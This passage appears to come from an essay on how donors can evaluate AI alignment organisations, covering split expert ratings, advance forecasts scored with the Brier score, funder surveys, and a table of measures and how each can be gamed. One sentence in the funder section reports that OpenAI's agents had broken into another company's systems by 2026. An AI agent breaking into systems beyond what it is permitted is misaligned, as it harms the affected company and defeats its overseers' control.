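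Averaging reviewers' scores causes more trouble in alignment than in biology. Suppose ten experts rate a project out of ten. If all of them give it 5, it is probably mediocre. If five give it 9 and five give it 1, the average is still 5, but the project may be excellent under one theory of the problem and useless under another. A donor should see each expert's score and view of what counts as progress.

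In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments and debate for several weeks. Afterwards the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe threatening humanity's survival by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at about 0.12 per cent. Reporting the groups separately kept their disagreement visible, since the midpoint, about 10 per cent, describes neither group. The panel also looked for questions that could be answered soon and would bring the two sides closer, but even the best of them was expected to close only a small part of the gap.

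People who worry about AI risk and people who are sceptical of it would probably rate an alignment institute differently, and more discussion may not resolve the difference. Each group's rating can still be useful to a donor who knows which group is closer to their own view. A project that both groups rate highly is a safer choice for a donor who isn't sure.

### Predictions written down in advance

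People often call a result obvious once they know it. A donor can guard against this by asking them beforehand what they expect. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how the best AI system would do on several tests a year later. They predicted a score of about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best system scored 50. Without the forecast, many people would have believed afterwards that they had expected a score near 50.

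Forecasts about the field itself are rarer. The 2022 edition of the staff count fitted a growth curve that predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. The later count found 604, so the forecast was a fifth too low. The same person made both counts and may have become better at finding organisations between them, which could explain some of the error. But he published his prediction and then checked it, which few organisations in the field have done with predictions about their own results.

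An institute could do this with its experiments. Before testing whether a new training method survives further training, it could ask people who hold different views for the probability that it will. One simple way to score the answers is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

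Suppose an optimist gives a method an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a sceptic gives it 20 per cent. If it survives, the optimist scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the sceptic (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, where lower is better. One result is weak evidence, since one in five methods given a 20 per cent chance should survive even if the sceptic's forecasts are accurate. After 30 such questions, a donor would have some idea whose judgement to trust.

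The forecasts also measure how much each experiment taught the field. If everybody gave a 95 per cent probability to the result that occurred, the experiment taught almost nothing, however well the staff carried it out. If the two camps disagreed beforehand and agreed afterwards, the experiment resolved some of their disagreement. An institute could still cheat by choosing questions with safe answers, so someone outside the institute should help write the questions. The method works only for questions that an experiment can settle within a few years.

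### Funders looking back

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2020 and 2023 its staff surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that funds this work, reports the 2023 results. Of 329 people, 60 per cent included at least one programme the team was funding in their top four influences, without being given a list to choose from. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, and 20 per cent named the careers service 80,000 Hours.

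Six people, or 2 per cent, named MATS. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS had only just started, so the result is a poor guide to its later importance. It shows how a review done too early can make a programme look negligible.

The account lists the survey's other weaknesses. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and respondents knew who was asking. More importantly, the survey covered only people who had entered the field. If a university group had 200 members and two became safety researchers, both might name it as an influence, and the survey would never reach the other 198. It would also miss people whom a programme had put off. One MATS alumnus said in the 2024 survey that the experience had been slightly negative overall and had slowed their involvement.

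Even so, the surveys are unusual because a funder went back after several years, asked an open question and published a number. A better version would start from a list of everyone the grants had reached, as the NIH study did, and have someone outside the funder run it.

People can still disagree about a grant's outcome in hindsight. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, the largest item in its AI spending that year. By 2026 OpenAI had trained some of the world's most capable models, and its agents had broken into another company's systems. Reviewers could establish what OpenAI did with the money and still disagree about whether the grant was among the best or the worst in the field.

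### The measures for a group of ten

Most of the technical alignment organisations in the 2025 staff count had ten people or fewer, and statistics that suit a programme of 400 are unreliable at that size. If eight of ten former staff were still in the field, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be anything from 44 to 97 per cent. A ten-person group might publish five conference papers in a year, and one rejection would change its output by a fifth. Examining a few cases in detail, such as a tool, an adopted test or a prediction that came true, is a better way to judge such a group. The ratings in the table take this into account.

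| Measure | What it shows | View of progress it assumes | How easily an institute could game it | Works for ten people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | Output | Whatever the definition of "safety" includes | Easily, by using fashionable words in abstracts | Barely |
| Citations | Attention from other researchers | Popular work is useful work | Fairly easily, by choosing popular topics | Only over many years |
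| Staff numbers | Input | None | Easily, by hiring | No |
| Alumni still in the field | Whether people stay | More safety researchers are better, which those worried about capabilities may dispute | Easily, by admitting people who are already committed | No |
| Alumni compared with runners-up | The difference made to careers | The same | With difficulty | No |
| Use of tools by researchers | Whether others find the tools helpful | Better tools lead to safer systems | Easily for downloads, with difficulty for published code | Yes |
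| Use by AI developers | Influence on the models that matter most | Helping today's developers makes AI safer | Fairly easily, by writing tests that companies will pass | Yes, case by case |
| Benchmarks and planted flaws | What a method does to a model | Mostly fewer failures, or better detection | Easily if the institute chooses the test | Yes |
| Expert ratings, reported by camp | Where experts agree and disagree | None, if nobody averages them | Fairly easily, by choosing the experts | Yes |
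| Predictions written in advance | Whether results were surprising, and whose judgement is good | Only that an experiment can settle the question | With difficulty, if outsiders write the questions | Yes, but slowly |
| Funder's review years later | Which grants people still credit | The funder's own | Fairly easily, since funders judge themselves | Yes, case by case |
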